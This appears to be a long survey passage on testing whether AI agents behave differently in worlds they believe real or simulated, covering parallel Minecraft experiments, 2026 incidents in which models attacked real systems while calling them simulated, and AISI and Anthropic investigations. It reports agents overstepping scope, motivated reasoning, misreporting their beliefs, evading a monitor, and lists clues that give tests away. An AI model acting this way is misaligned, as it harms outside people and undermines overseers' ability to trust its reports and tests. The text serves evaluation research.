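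| Label | Runs | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Scratch | 200 | 22 | 11% |

The gap is 8 points. Its standard error is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 200 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 200) ≈ 0.025

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 3 to 13 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the real effect could be small or quite large.

Matched pairs would narrow the interval only a little. If the 400 runs were 200 pairs with shared seeds, and the agent damaged the cabin under both labels in 5 pairs, only under "live" in 1, and only under "scratch" in 17, the interval would run from about 4 to 12 percentage points. The pairs would be more useful for finding the cause, because the researchers could search those 17 pairs for the step at which the two runs diverged.

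The reason for the gap is less clear. The agent may have concluded that damage in the scratch world hurts nobody, which is true if the label is true. Many considerate people would pull down a cabin in a world about to be deleted. Or the agent may have read the label as permission, or responded to the word "scratch" as programming texts use it, without thinking about simulations. Researchers can check the effect of wording by repeating the test with different phrases for the same fact, and the effect of implied permission by adding to both labels that the agent has no permission to damage buildings.

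Even an agent with good reasons for the gap may be unsafe, because its care for the real cabin then depends on getting the label right. If it mistook a live world for a scratch one, its rate of damage could rise from 3% to 11%. The 3% figure is also uncertain, since six harmful runs out of 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 6%.

A test that finds no gap is also hard to interpret. The agent may treat both worlds with the same care, or it may believe neither label and think both worlds are tests. Researchers can check whether the agent has read the label by giving it a task that depends on the label, such as clearing a field only if the world is scratch. An agent that does this correctly has understood the label but may still think it is false.

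One experiment can also vary both the label and the game. The agent plays either the genuine game or an imperfect copy, and each can carry either label, which makes four combinations. In one of them, the copy is labelled as genuine, but items in the agent's bag keep turning into other items. If the agent still follows the label, it trusts what people say over what it sees. If it ignores the label, the copy's faults have revealed that the game is a copy.

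### Real logs or a cheap imitation

An agent can know which world is live and still not care about that world in particular. The imitation test checks for this by letting the agent choose where to work. The agent knows that ten logs in a chest in the live world count as success. It also knows that one command in scratch fills an identical chest with identical logs, but that nothing in scratch counts. An agent that wants logs in the live chest should chop wood there, while one that only wants to see a chest full of logs can do so much faster in scratch.

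In the twin and label tests, each run uses a new copy of the agent that has information about only one world. This test has to relax that part of the separation because one agent needs information about both worlds, so its memory spans them. The worlds themselves stay separate, and nothing the agent does in scratch can change the count in live.

If an agent learned from rewards, its training must not have already settled the question. If the researchers rewarded it for full chests in scratch, they trained it to pursue them. Armstrong (2021), in *Immobile AI makes a move*, proposed an experiment that avoids this problem. An agent is fixed in place in a three-dimensional world and moves objects with a laser. It gets a reward for moving black cubes to the bottom right of its view, where another agent picks them up and passes them along a chain. Then the researchers let it walk around. It can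 keep learning about its surroundings, but it gets no further information about the reward.

While the agent couldn't move, "pass the cubes along" and "make a cube move down and to the right in my view" called for the same actions. Once it can walk, they come apart, and Armstrong describes two obvious ways in which it could extend its old reward:

- The *ultra-conservative* way is to return to the starting position, look straight ahead and go on moving cubes with the laser.
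- The *wireheaded* way is to turn its head so that a cube drifts down and to the right across its view. *Wireheading* means getting the signal of success without the success.

He wanted the agent to produce a range of such candidate rewards itself and then find out which one was meant, perhaps by asking the programmers. The post describes a plan and reports no results. In reply, Rohin Shah, the first-named author of the BASALT proposal, pointed to a related method that treats a stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. He wrote that at least one project had tried to scale up that method and found it hard to get working.

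In the two-world version, researchers would train the wood agent only in the live world, where filling the chest and seeing it full always happen together. They would then open the scratch world and stop giving rewards. The ultra-conservative agent would pass this test by returning to its old chest in the live world, even though it has not learned what the logs are for. Researchers could detect this by moving the live chest. An agent whose goal is to deliver the logs would look for the chest, while one that only repeats its old routine would drop them where the chest used to be.

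Researchers need to see the agent make several choices, with the options taking different amounts of time, to tell how much it values each one. Suppose it discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, and a chest full of real logs takes 200 steps while a fake full chest takes 10. The real chest is then worth 0.99^200, or about 0.13 of its full value, and the fake is worth 0.90 times w, where w is how much the agent values a fake full chest compared with a real one. The agent picks the fake if w is more than about 0.15. If the fake takes 190 steps, the agent picks it only if w is above about 0.90. Researchers could estimate w by increasing the number of steps the fake takes until the agent switches to the real chest. An agent that picks a quick fake but returns to real work when the fake takes a little longer does value the live world, though not enough to pass up a large shortcut.

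If both worlds have the same seed, the agent could also visit the scratch world to explore it quickly and use what it learns as a map of the live world. Researchers who count visits would mistake this for an interest in fake logs. They can avoid the mistake by giving the worlds different seeds, or by counting only the world where the agent finishes the job.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed testing AI designs inside a simulation built from a learned model of the real world. Each real observation and action would have exactly one simulated counterpart, so researchers could run the same kind of agent in the simulation. They would define the test agent's goal in advance, entirely in terms of the simulated world. Hibbard argued that such an agent would have no reason to fake good behaviour in order to escape, because nothing outside the simulation would have value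 to it. He compared it to a person, who has no urge to escape into a simulation.

The argument is sound for an agent whose developers wrote its goal as a formula, but a trained agent doesn't come with one. Its developers choose the rewards or examples and then have to find out what goals it learned, which is the purpose of the imitation test. Hibbard's method also changes the agent it is meant to test. A useful AI needs goals about the real world, and he accepts that an agent with such goals might try to manipulate its testers. If developers test a version with goals about a simulation and release one with goals about the real world, the released version has a motive for deception that the tested one lacked.

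### How separation fails

Two copies of a game on one computer can affect each other through channels outside the game world, most obviously the agent's own memory. A language-model agent may keep notes, a skill library or a folder of scripts. If the agent writes in scratch that nobody minded the broken cabin, and reads that note in live, its conduct in live partly reflects what happened in scratch. Even without notes, an agent that keeps training between runs has changed by the time it reaches the second world.

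Items can also carry over between worlds. A soft reset, which restores the world without restarting the engine, may leave an axe in the character's inventory. The agent that starts with the axe will then cut more wood, and possibly more of the cabin, for a reason unrelated to which world it is in.

Two worlds on the same server can affect each other in ways that are hard to notice. If many blocks are exploding in a scratch world, the server may run the live world more slowly, so the agent gets fewer actions per game day. The agent could also infer from the delay that another world exists. Shared chat or player accounts can carry messages directly between the worlds.

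*MC-EvoBench* has the most careful rules among recent Minecraft tests for what can pass between worlds, though it tests whether an agent's experience in one world makes it better at a related task in another. It sorts everything that could carry over into two groups. Items, tools, position and terrain changes belong to the world, and the researchers reset all of them. Memories, prompts and model updates belong to the agent. The researchers freeze and record this second group between the first world (the source) and the second (the target), and they carry over only what they declared in advance.

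If the agent then does better in the target world, an axe left in its bag can't be the reason. Something else about the first world still could be, so the researchers compare four conditions:

| What the agent brings | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How well it does without earlier experience |
| Experience of a related task | Whether that experience makes a difference |
| Experience of an unrelated task | Whether any experience would have done as well |
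| Related experience in shuffled order | Whether the order of the tasks matters |

Every condition gets the same number of steps. If the agent dies early in the source world, new episodes start until it has used all its steps, so that agents that die often don't get less practice. The researchers repeated each condition with five random seeds, all on the same map.

Related experience gave no stable benefit. It didn't help with wooden or stone tools, and a small gain in a task with different kinds of wood depended on a single seed. All the intervals included zero. Without the repeats and controls, that seed's result could have looked like learning. The conditions weren't perfectly matched, since agents in the related condition made more progress in the source world and used more computation on the longer tasks. Even a clear gain could therefore have come from these differences.

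The same rules would apply more strictly to a live-and-scratch experiment. In the twin and label tests, nothing should be allowed to cross between the worlds.

Researchers can carry information between the worlds even if the files are set up correctly. Suppose they have 20 versions of an agent, each of which damages the cabin in 10% of runs in either world. They test each version 20 times in scratch and move one with a clean record into live. Each version has a 12% chance of completing its 20 runs without damage, so there is a 93% chance that at least one will. In live, the chosen version damages the cabin in 10% of runs. The researchers created the whole difference by choosing a version that got lucky in scratch, but it could look as if the agent had faked good behavior in the simulation and stopped in reality. They can avoid this by discarding the runs they used to choose the version and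 testing it again in both worlds.

Hibbard also thought a simulated agent could reach the real world through its testers. An agent that knew it was in a simulation might bribe them by promising to work for them in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favour. He therefore wanted every simulation to finish before anyone looked at it, so that testers who accepted a bribe could no longer help the agent. He noted that testers might be tempted even without an offer, since they would know what a powerful AI could do for them, and he relied on a culture of openness to guard against this. He also cited the philosopher David Chalmers, who had concluded that information will inevitably flow both ways between a simulated world and the real one.

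A short Minecraft run is easy to finish first. Finishing first is less practical if the experiment needs people to play alongside the agent, because each player brings in outside knowledge and takes impressions back out. In that case, the same players shouldn't appear in both worlds, since someone whose house the agent wrecked in the scratch world may treat the agent differently in the live one.

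Before introducing any difference, researchers can check for all these kinds of leaks by running the whole experiment with two identical worlds that carry the same label. The true distance between the worlds is 0, so any gap in behavior larger than chance would produce means there is a leak.

### Worlds sealed from the start

Even if two worlds have no connection, an agent entering one keeps what it already knew. A language model's training data includes text about Minecraft, simulations and AI testing. Jacob Cannell proposed isolating agents more thoroughly by having them learn only from a sealed simulated world, which he calls a *simbox*. This world would contain no information about computers or the society that built it. Developers could then watch whether the agents come to care about others, improve the designs that do best, and repeat the test.

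The agents' world is sealed off to protect the evidence, since an agent that has never heard of a simulation is less likely to behave well for the sake of an audience. A capable agent might still work out that it is in one. Sealing the world also means that developers can't start from a language model trained on the internet. The agents would have to learn language from scratch, as children do, surrounded by others who talk to them. One critic called this an unsolved problem and thought that training on human text was much easier. A supporter replied that the method was obvious but had hardly been tried, and guessed that it would take at least ten years' worth of data, perhaps from a thousand volunteers who each gave a couple of weeks.

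Developers would also have to decide what happens after a good result, and discussion of the idea has produced three options:

- Shut down the agent that behaved well, and raise a new one of the same design in the real world with a robot body.
- Tell the agent that its world was a simulation, and let it out.
- Raise a new agent in the simulation, but tell it the truth from the beginning and let it out when it is older.

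None of these options preserves the conditions under which the total variation limit holds. A new agent that grows up with a robot body has a different history and ends up with a different policy, so it is not the fixed agent that the developers tested. The agent that learns the truth is the same one, but the news works like a label, and its conduct could then change by any amount. The third option at least lets developers see how an agent behaves when it knows that it is in a simulation, but not how the same agent behaves when it thinks that it isn't.

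A parallel-worlds experiment could test the second option on a small scale. Researchers would raise an agent in one game world, tell it that the world was a simulation, then move it to another and call that one real. If the agent stopped respecting property after the news, the researchers would find out with only a few game blocks damaged.

### What EleutherAI proposed and what it ran

The project closest to this design is EleutherAI's Alignment MineTest. *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* (2023) describes the problem behind it. Any mechanism for correcting an AI is part of the same environment as the AI, so the AI can interfere with it. The standard example is wireheading, which here means taking control of the reward signal. The project's long-term goal was a sandbox for studying such failures.

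According to the project page, EleutherAI also wanted to study *corrigibility*, roughly an agent's willingness to let its operators update it or shut it down. It hoped to demonstrate failures in ordinary reward-trained agents and then develop ways to prevent them. It also planned experiments on misgeneralisation, in which an agent carries the wrong lesson from training into a new situation, as Armstrong's cube-mover would if it turned its head.

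The team reported a much simpler experiment. It built Minetester, trained the wood-cutting agent and examined the agent's network. The reward came from a server script that the agent could not change, so the agent could not have wireheaded by tampering with it. To test for that, the team would have had to put the reward within the character's reach, for instance by adding a lever that raises the count without any wood. In July 2023, EleutherAI's listed next steps were a newer interface, support for several agents, tools for recording players, and agents that learn a model of their world.

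None of these accounts describes a pair of parallel worlds or a completed test of corrigibility. No published experiment appears to have run the twin, label and imitation tests together on one agent, but the parts exist separately. Ness and colleagues can produce matched runs that differ in one chosen respect, *MC-EvoBench* has working rules for what may pass from one world to the next, and Luanti lets a researcher script both worlds and the lever.

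## How agents tell a simulation from the real world

The live world and the scratch world in a parallel-worlds experiment are both simulations, so telling them apart doesn't show that an agent can tell a simulation from the real world. In the summer of 2026, two organisations disclosed that agents had attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills, mostly while describing those systems as simulated. The investigations that followed are the best evidence so far on how agents decide what is real and whether that decision changes what they do.

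### Two kinds of awareness

*Simulation awareness* is an agent's belief, or stated suspicion, that its environment is simulated. *Evaluation awareness* is its belief, or stated suspicion, that it is being tested. The two often occur together because most tests use simulated settings, but an agent can have either without the other.

An AI agent helping on a family's Minecraft server can know that the world is simulated and have no reason to think anyone is testing it. An agent can also know that something is real and still think it is part of a test. Anthropic describes such a case in a September 2026 assessment of incidents involving its own models. In an exercise where Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company, the model found a real company with a similar name. It recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it.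 When researchers replayed the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its mistake was about permission, so a better sense of what was real would not have corrected it.

An agent can also know that it is being tested but be wrong about what the test measures. These exercises are openly tests of skill, of a type called *capture the flag*, in which the agent has to find hidden text on a computer set up for the purpose. The agent may not suspect that somebody is also watching its conduct, and whether it does probably affects its behavior more than knowing that its skill is being tested.

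### Real systems taken for simulated ones

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, ran such an exercise with Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model tried to plant harmful code in software maintained by someone who was not involved in the exercise, and it referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

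Anthropic's own tests produced four similar incidents, but in these the agent was told it had no internet access, when in fact a configuration error had left the connection open. In one, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, an unreleased research model lost contact with its practice target, searched for it and broke into unrelated organisations' systems. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company. The other two were Opus 4.7's attack and an earlier one by a version of Opus 4.6.

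An instruction that says there is no internet is a good reason to start out expecting a simulation. It isn't a reason to go on expecting one whatever turns up. If e is something the agent observes, the odds should change like this:

P(simulated | e) / P(real | e) = [P(e | simulated) / P(e | real)] × [P(simulated) / P(real)]

Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is in a simulation, then makes independent observations that are each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After two observations the odds are about even, and after four they are about 100 to 1 that the internet is real.

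Mythos 5 did not weigh the evidence in this way. Anthropic took each result the model received during its incident and showed it, without the surrounding context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies classed 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address whether the rest were real. The false instruction might excuse a different conclusion, but it hardly explains why the model seemed to read so much of the same evidence the other way. The research model did better but was also biased. While it was deliberately testing whether the internet was real, it read 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for fresh copies.

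In AISI's own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked Mythos 5 many times whether the software's maintainer was a real person. They collected 15 kinds of bad argument from the answers of the models they tested. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant. Real people who use AI assistants have such files too, so this should barely change the odds. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes the conclusion. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, although that was the actual date.

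All 15 arguments led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone should also have produced some flawed arguments that the maintainer was real. (The maintainer was real, so the researchers may have been slower to find fault with such arguments.) Both research teams interpret the pattern as *motivated reasoning*, in which an agent reaches the conclusion that lets it continue its task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours such reasoning when it helps models finish tasks, but they had no access to the training. Anthropic did have access and could not find a single root cause.

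### What eight models said in AISI's simulated tests

AISI then built 100 simulated exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. In each, the agent had a legitimate target, a record of failed attempts, and an opportunity to attack somebody outside the exercise instead. Nothing the agent did reached the internet; another language model made up the results of its commands.

Järviniemi and colleagues had a language model classify the agents' reasoning, and they kept several things apart:

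- An agent *considered* that a service was simulated if it raised the possibility at all, however tentatively.
- It *stated* that a service was simulated, or real, if it seemed to accept this as a working premise. Every run with a statement that a service was simulated also counted as considering it.
- Suspicion that the results of its commands were fabricated had its own pair of categories. An agent can think that a website is a copy built for the exercise and still think its commands are really running on something.
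- Suspicion that the exercise was a test of alignment, meaning a test of conduct, also had its own category.

In more than half of their runs, most of the eight models considered the possibility that internet services might be simulated. Every model except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and many runs contained both statements at different points. A single label for what the agent believed would therefore often be wrong for part of the run.

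| Model | Runs in which it attempted the full attack | Runs in which it stated that results were fabricated | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
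| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |

Astra was right that its results were fabricated, because another model was making them up. Its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret because it may have attacked thinking that nobody could be hurt, although its instructions still didn't allow the attack. Mythos 5 doesn't have that excuse, because it seldom said that the results were fabricated, and it attacked almost twice as often. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks, since the model mostly gave up because the attack seemed difficult.

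Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases. Its successors suspected a test far more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

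### Whether the belief changed the action

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, convincing it that they were real should have stopped it. Both investigations tried this by editing the agent's history and having the same policy continue from the edited version. This resembles the label test for parallel worlds, except that the agent sees evidence about which world it is in instead of being told.

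On long tasks, a language-model agent periodically replaces its full history with a summary it writes. In its summary, Mythos 5 called the maintainer's circle "personas", so it later read its own earlier assumption stated as fact. AISI's researchers removed that wording and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real outsider. Then they either let the agent continue for 50 turns with simulated results or asked it about the situation.

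With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. Five other models also attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. For three of the five, this mismatch between answers and actions mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

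Anthropic found much the same when it replayed its own incident. Researchers inserted stronger signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the harmful package. The share of replays in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

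The model's own recent activity seems to have influenced it more than the evidence did. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three turns had passed since. A scope warning at the start of an hours-long run may therefore have little effect.

The research model's belief affected its behaviour. In replays from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its stop in the original run was partly luck. It backed off every time when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the company was real, and never when they wrote that the internet was simulated. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping the run, half of the runs would still be going after about 120 actions. Anthropic points out that the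 chances may not be independent, in which case some runs might never stop.

Newer models may be more like the research model. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions in about 80% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The statement was true this time, so the experiment can't show whether they would have said and done the same on the real internet.

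### What gives a simulation away

To run tests that agents take for real, researchers need to know what agents notice. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of the life-support equipment of a simulated lunar base. Early versions of the simulator gave themselves away in several ways:

| Clue | Correction |
|---|---|
| Equipment read zero at the start because nothing had run yet | Run the base for 24 simulated hours before the agent arrives |
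| Sensor times counted up from zero | Use ordinary calendar dates |
| The crew had placeholder names | Use the names of living astronauts |
| Two readings taken one after the other had the same time | Advance the clock slightly with every command |
| Sensor names and reporting conventions belonged to a known simulator | Rename the sensors and hide the conventions |
| An agent could open the simulator's own files | Restrict its access |
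| Crew members briefly vanished, and units disagreed with the controls | Fix the faults |

Most of these clues come from the software around the simulated world and have little to do with physics. A twin test in a block world would have the same problem, because a log file or a clock that restarts at zero could reveal which copy of the game the agent is in, even if the graphics were more realistic.

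After the corrections, the agents stopped calling the base a simulation in the reports they wrote after each shift. Words such as "simulation" appeared in three reports across 672 runs, and none of the three claimed that the agent was in one. The reports alone don't show whether the agents believed the base was real. Some models also returned a record of their reasoning, and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used such words there in 54 of 72 runs during the first six shifts alone. In nearly all of those 54 runs, it used them on the first shift. GPT-6 Luna used such words in its reasoning in 25 of 74 runs. GPT-5.6 and the Claude models returned no reasoning records, so nobody can tell whether they had the same thought.

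GPT-6 Astra used one of the words in 1 of 33 runs in the base, but in 89% of AISI's exercises it stated that its results were fabricated. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Habdank counted keywords in what may have been a summary of the reasoning, while AISI classified full reasoning. The keyword count is also rough, since an engineer who never doubted that the base was real might talk about simulating its airflow. Still, the difference is so large that simulation awareness probably depends heavily on the setting. A developer can't measure it once and treat the result as a fixed property of the model.

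### Why an agent's word is not enough

When Anthropic first disclosed its incidents on 30 July 2026, it said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this on the fact that the models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. One outside reader guessed at the time, in a forum post titled *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, that the models had been rationalising. By September Anthropic largely agreed, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

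An agent can change what it says about whether its actions are real without any new evidence. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. When asked at one point for the probability that its target was real, it said 5%, which was a good reason to stop because it might have been attacking a stranger. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2% and carried on, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

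AISI similarly found that as Mythos 5 went further with its attack, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated. But in 18 of 25 runs, a language model that reviewed the incoming results judged them to be evidence against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged them to favour a connection in only one run.

Researchers can try to interpret a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic used a tool that turns this activity into short descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called its surroundings simulated, the tool found signs that the model internally treated them as real. The model could have had doubts it didn't express. But the tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats the result as only a weak hint.

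Developers also use a model's stated reasoning to catch bad behaviour. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems was later tested on the Mythos 5 incident and would have missed it, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the incident as having no real stakes.

An agent that claims to be in a simulation may not be in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. If a model claims to be in a simulation in 89% of simulated runs and 0.76% of real ones, and one run in a thousand is simulated, then only about one claim in ten is correct. An operator who ignored misconduct whenever the model claimed to be in a simulation would mostly be ignoring real misconduct.

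Reasoning records are still useful. AISI says it could not have understood its incident without them. But experiments that change the evidence an agent sees and then count its actions are more reliable, because they don't depend on the agent giving an accurate and complete account of why it acted.

### A stream of bits, or a world too large to fake

Today's agents can misjudge whether a setting is real or simulated. Their mistakes don't show whether a simulation could imitate the real world so perfectly that even a very capable agent could not tell the difference.

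In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) argue that a simulation could in principle be indistinguishable from the real world to an AI agent. Researchers know how such an agent runs on a computer, and nothing important changes if it runs inside a simulation on the same computer. Everything the agent perceives arrives as a stream of bits. If the simulation delivers the same stream as the real world, even a very capable agent cannot tell which one it is in.

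Kovarik and colleagues expect that, in practice, a convincing simulation becomes much harder to build as the agent interacts more with the world. In their clearest example, two donors each submit a program to a trusted third party. Each program receives a list of numbers from earlier simulated rounds and returns a donation of up to $100,000. Kovarik and colleagues are confident that, barring flaws in the set-up, neither program could tell whether its answer will move real money. If the programs could instead access their owners' bank accounts, the third party would have to build a convincing copy of each bank's online system.

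Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, take the other side. On their book's website, in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, they give three reasons why a sufficiently intelligent AI would recognise reality:

- Reality contains an explanation of where the AI came from. Physics and evolved primates could produce an AI, and the laws of Minecraft could not.
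- It contains far more computing power than running the AI requires, whereas games and test environments are usually much smaller than the AI inside them.
- It responds intelligently. If a superhuman AI makes a clever trade on the stock market, the next day may bring a billion trades by people reacting to it. Its developers could fake a billion stupid trades, but not a billion that show human intelligence.

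These positions conflict less than they seem to. The bit-stream argument works only if somebody can produce the right bits, and in the trading example no developer could. Kovarik and colleagues have a strong case when it comes to a program that receives a few numbers or an agent moved between two copies of the same game, and Yudkowsky and Soares have one when it comes to a superhuman AI with free access to the internet and plenty of time. Much of what people want from AI lies between these cases. For that middle range, Kovarik and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent can be capable enough for a task and still simple enough to fool about it.

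Developers can also make a simulation harder to distinguish from the real world by limiting what the agent sees when it acts for real. The donation programs can't tell a real round from a simulated one because they receive only numbers in both. This wouldn't work for a robot sent to fetch wood from a garden, because it has to see the tree.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that smart AIs spot lies and that this one would be easy. Mythos 5 had access to the real internet and kept calling it a simulation. This seems to be only weak evidence against their claim, because they have superhuman AI in mind and Mythos 5 is far from that. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the evidence correctly, so the incident shows that an agent can fail to use evidence it is able to recognise.

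### Keeping an agent unsure

Yudkowsky and Soares were responding to a proposal they say they have heard from people at AI companies. Developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one that it might take for reality, and repeat this several times. When they then released it into the real world, it would suspect another simulation and behave well in case its makers were watching.

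Suppose the AI thinks it is in a simulation with probability p. If it seizes power there, it expects a loss L when the developers find out. If the world is real, it expects a gain G. Then it holds back when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

At p = 0.5, the loss only has to be larger than the gain, but at p = 0.01 it has to be more than 99 times as large. The objection that reality is easy to recognise amounts to a claim that p will be tiny when it matters.

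The proposal has a problem even if the AI remains unsure whether its world is real. The inequality describes an agent that behaves well out of fear of being caught, but doubt has the opposite effect on an agent that behaves well because it cares about people. If that agent is 90% sure that the people around it are simulated, and gives simulated people no weight, it will expect an action to do only a tenth of the harm it would expect if it were sure they were real. The 2026 incidents look more like this second case, since the agents used "it's only a simulation" as a reason to go ahead. Repeatedly showing an agent that apparently real worlds are fake could make that excuse more convincing.

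Uncertainty can produce good conduct under the right conditions, and Kovarik and colleagues describe some. Two agents face a choice between cooperating with and betraying each other. Before they choose, a device shows them a simulation of themselves in the same situation, and those simulated agents first see a simulation of their own, and so on. Each time the device tries to start another layer, it has a small chance of refusing, say 1%, so there are on average 99 simulated rounds for each real one. An agent that betrays its partner in one layer gives the agents in the layers above a reason to betray in return. Since any given agent is probably simulated, cooperation pays. (The same arrangement can also stabilise unfair deals.)

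This works because the agents know the rules, see the same kind of input in every layer, and care about a real outcome that their simulated conduct affects. Releasing an AI into a series of ever larger worlds guarantees none of these conditions. It also shows the AI several worlds that turn out to be simulated, and the AI might learn what they have in common.

### Simulation Theology

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that accepts that its developers' world is real to them but still wonders whether the whole universe is a simulation run by someone else. They reply that it would have no particular reason to think those simulators cared how it treated people. It could just as well imagine simulators who wanted it to treat people badly.

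In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) tries to supply the missing reason with *Simulation Theology*, a worldview for AI systems. In this worldview, our universe is a training run, much like the simulations in which engineers train robots. Human lives provide the training data, and whoever runs the simulation sees everything in it. An AI inside the simulation produces no useful data of its own. If the AI killed, enslaved or manipulated people, it would spoil the run, and the simulation might be shut down, ending the AI along with everything else.

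The paper gives a condition for when this should deter a harmful plan:

p × q × L > G

Here p is the probability that the AI gives to the worldview, q is the chance that the plan would trigger an intervention, L is the value the AI places on the run continuing, and G is what it expects to gain from the plan. If L is 1,000 times G and q is one half, any p above 0.2% is enough to deter the AI. This threshold is low, but the same arithmetic works for any story with a large enough penalty. The effect would be canceled exactly by a rival story with the same probabilities and stakes in which the simulators punish an AI for sparing people.

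Habdank's rules for honesty make a high p harder to achieve. Developers have to tell the AI that the worldview is constructed and its central premise is unsettled, and Habdank says he chose humanity as its purpose because that serves alignment. A capable reasoner might see this as good reason to give the story very little weight. He acknowledges that an AI that lost its belief would also lose any restraint that depended on it, and that an AI could claim to hold the belief without holding it. He therefore wants the AI to value human flourishing first, with the threat only as a backstop.

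The paper reports no experiments, and nobody has trained the worldview into a model. It proposes comparing nine versions of one model, including one trained on the full worldview, one taught only that it is always observed, one given the worldview's commitments as plain rules, and one given an equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to safety. Habdank says developers should use the plain rules if they work as well as the worldview. A first test could put each text into an existing model's instructions without any training, though the model might only act as if it believed the text.

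Under this worldview, everything around the agent is simulated, but harming people still counts. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that harming people didn't count because its surroundings were simulated. Researchers could also put the trained models through exercises like AISI's and count how often they reason this way.

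## Whether skills learned in block worlds carry over

To fetch wood from a real garden, a robot has to find a tree, get to it, saw through the trunk and carry the pieces back. An agent can practise all of these steps in Minecraft, but some of the practice is much more useful than the rest. Going around a pond to reach a tree is a similar problem in both places, but cutting the tree is different because in Minecraft it means holding down a button.

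### What a block world leaves out

| Difference | In Minecraft | In a garden | Skills that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Simple textures on cubes | Glare, shadows, leaves that hide the trunk | Recognising objects, judging distance |
| Contact and force | A block breaks after enough digging | The saw binds and the log is heavy | Cutting, gripping, lifting, keeping balance |
| Timing | Fixed ticks, and researchers can make the game wait | Motors lag, and a falling branch doesn't wait | Dodging, catching, walking on rough ground |
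| Sensor noise | A clean picture | Blur, dirt on the lens, drifting position estimates | Staying on a path, checking that a grip is secure |
| Wear | A tool works fully until it breaks | The blade gets blunt and the battery runs down | Long jobs, judging how hard to push |
| Actions that cannot be undone | Researchers can reload the world | A felled tree stays felled | Learning by trial and error, knowing when to check first |

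*World2Minecraft* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds real rooms in the game. It treats an ordinary block as about one cubic metre, which is far too coarse for a chair leg or a door handle. It also says that the game's gravity closely mirrors real physical laws, which is roughly true of a character who walks off a ledge but not of trees, which can hang in the air unsupported.

Planning depends least on the differences in the table. An agent that has learned to get a tool before going to the tree could use the same plan in a garden. But a plan can depend on the game's own rules. When Ju and colleagues removed the Minecraft tasks that depended on such rules, fewer than half of their tasks remained.

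### How small errors add up

Suppose researchers had a simulator of the garden in which, after any history and any next action by the robot, the simulated and real probabilities for the next observation differ by at most δ in total variation distance. This measure is also used to bound how differently an agent can behave in two parallel worlds. Suppose also that the robot starts the same way and uses the same policy in the simulator and the real garden.

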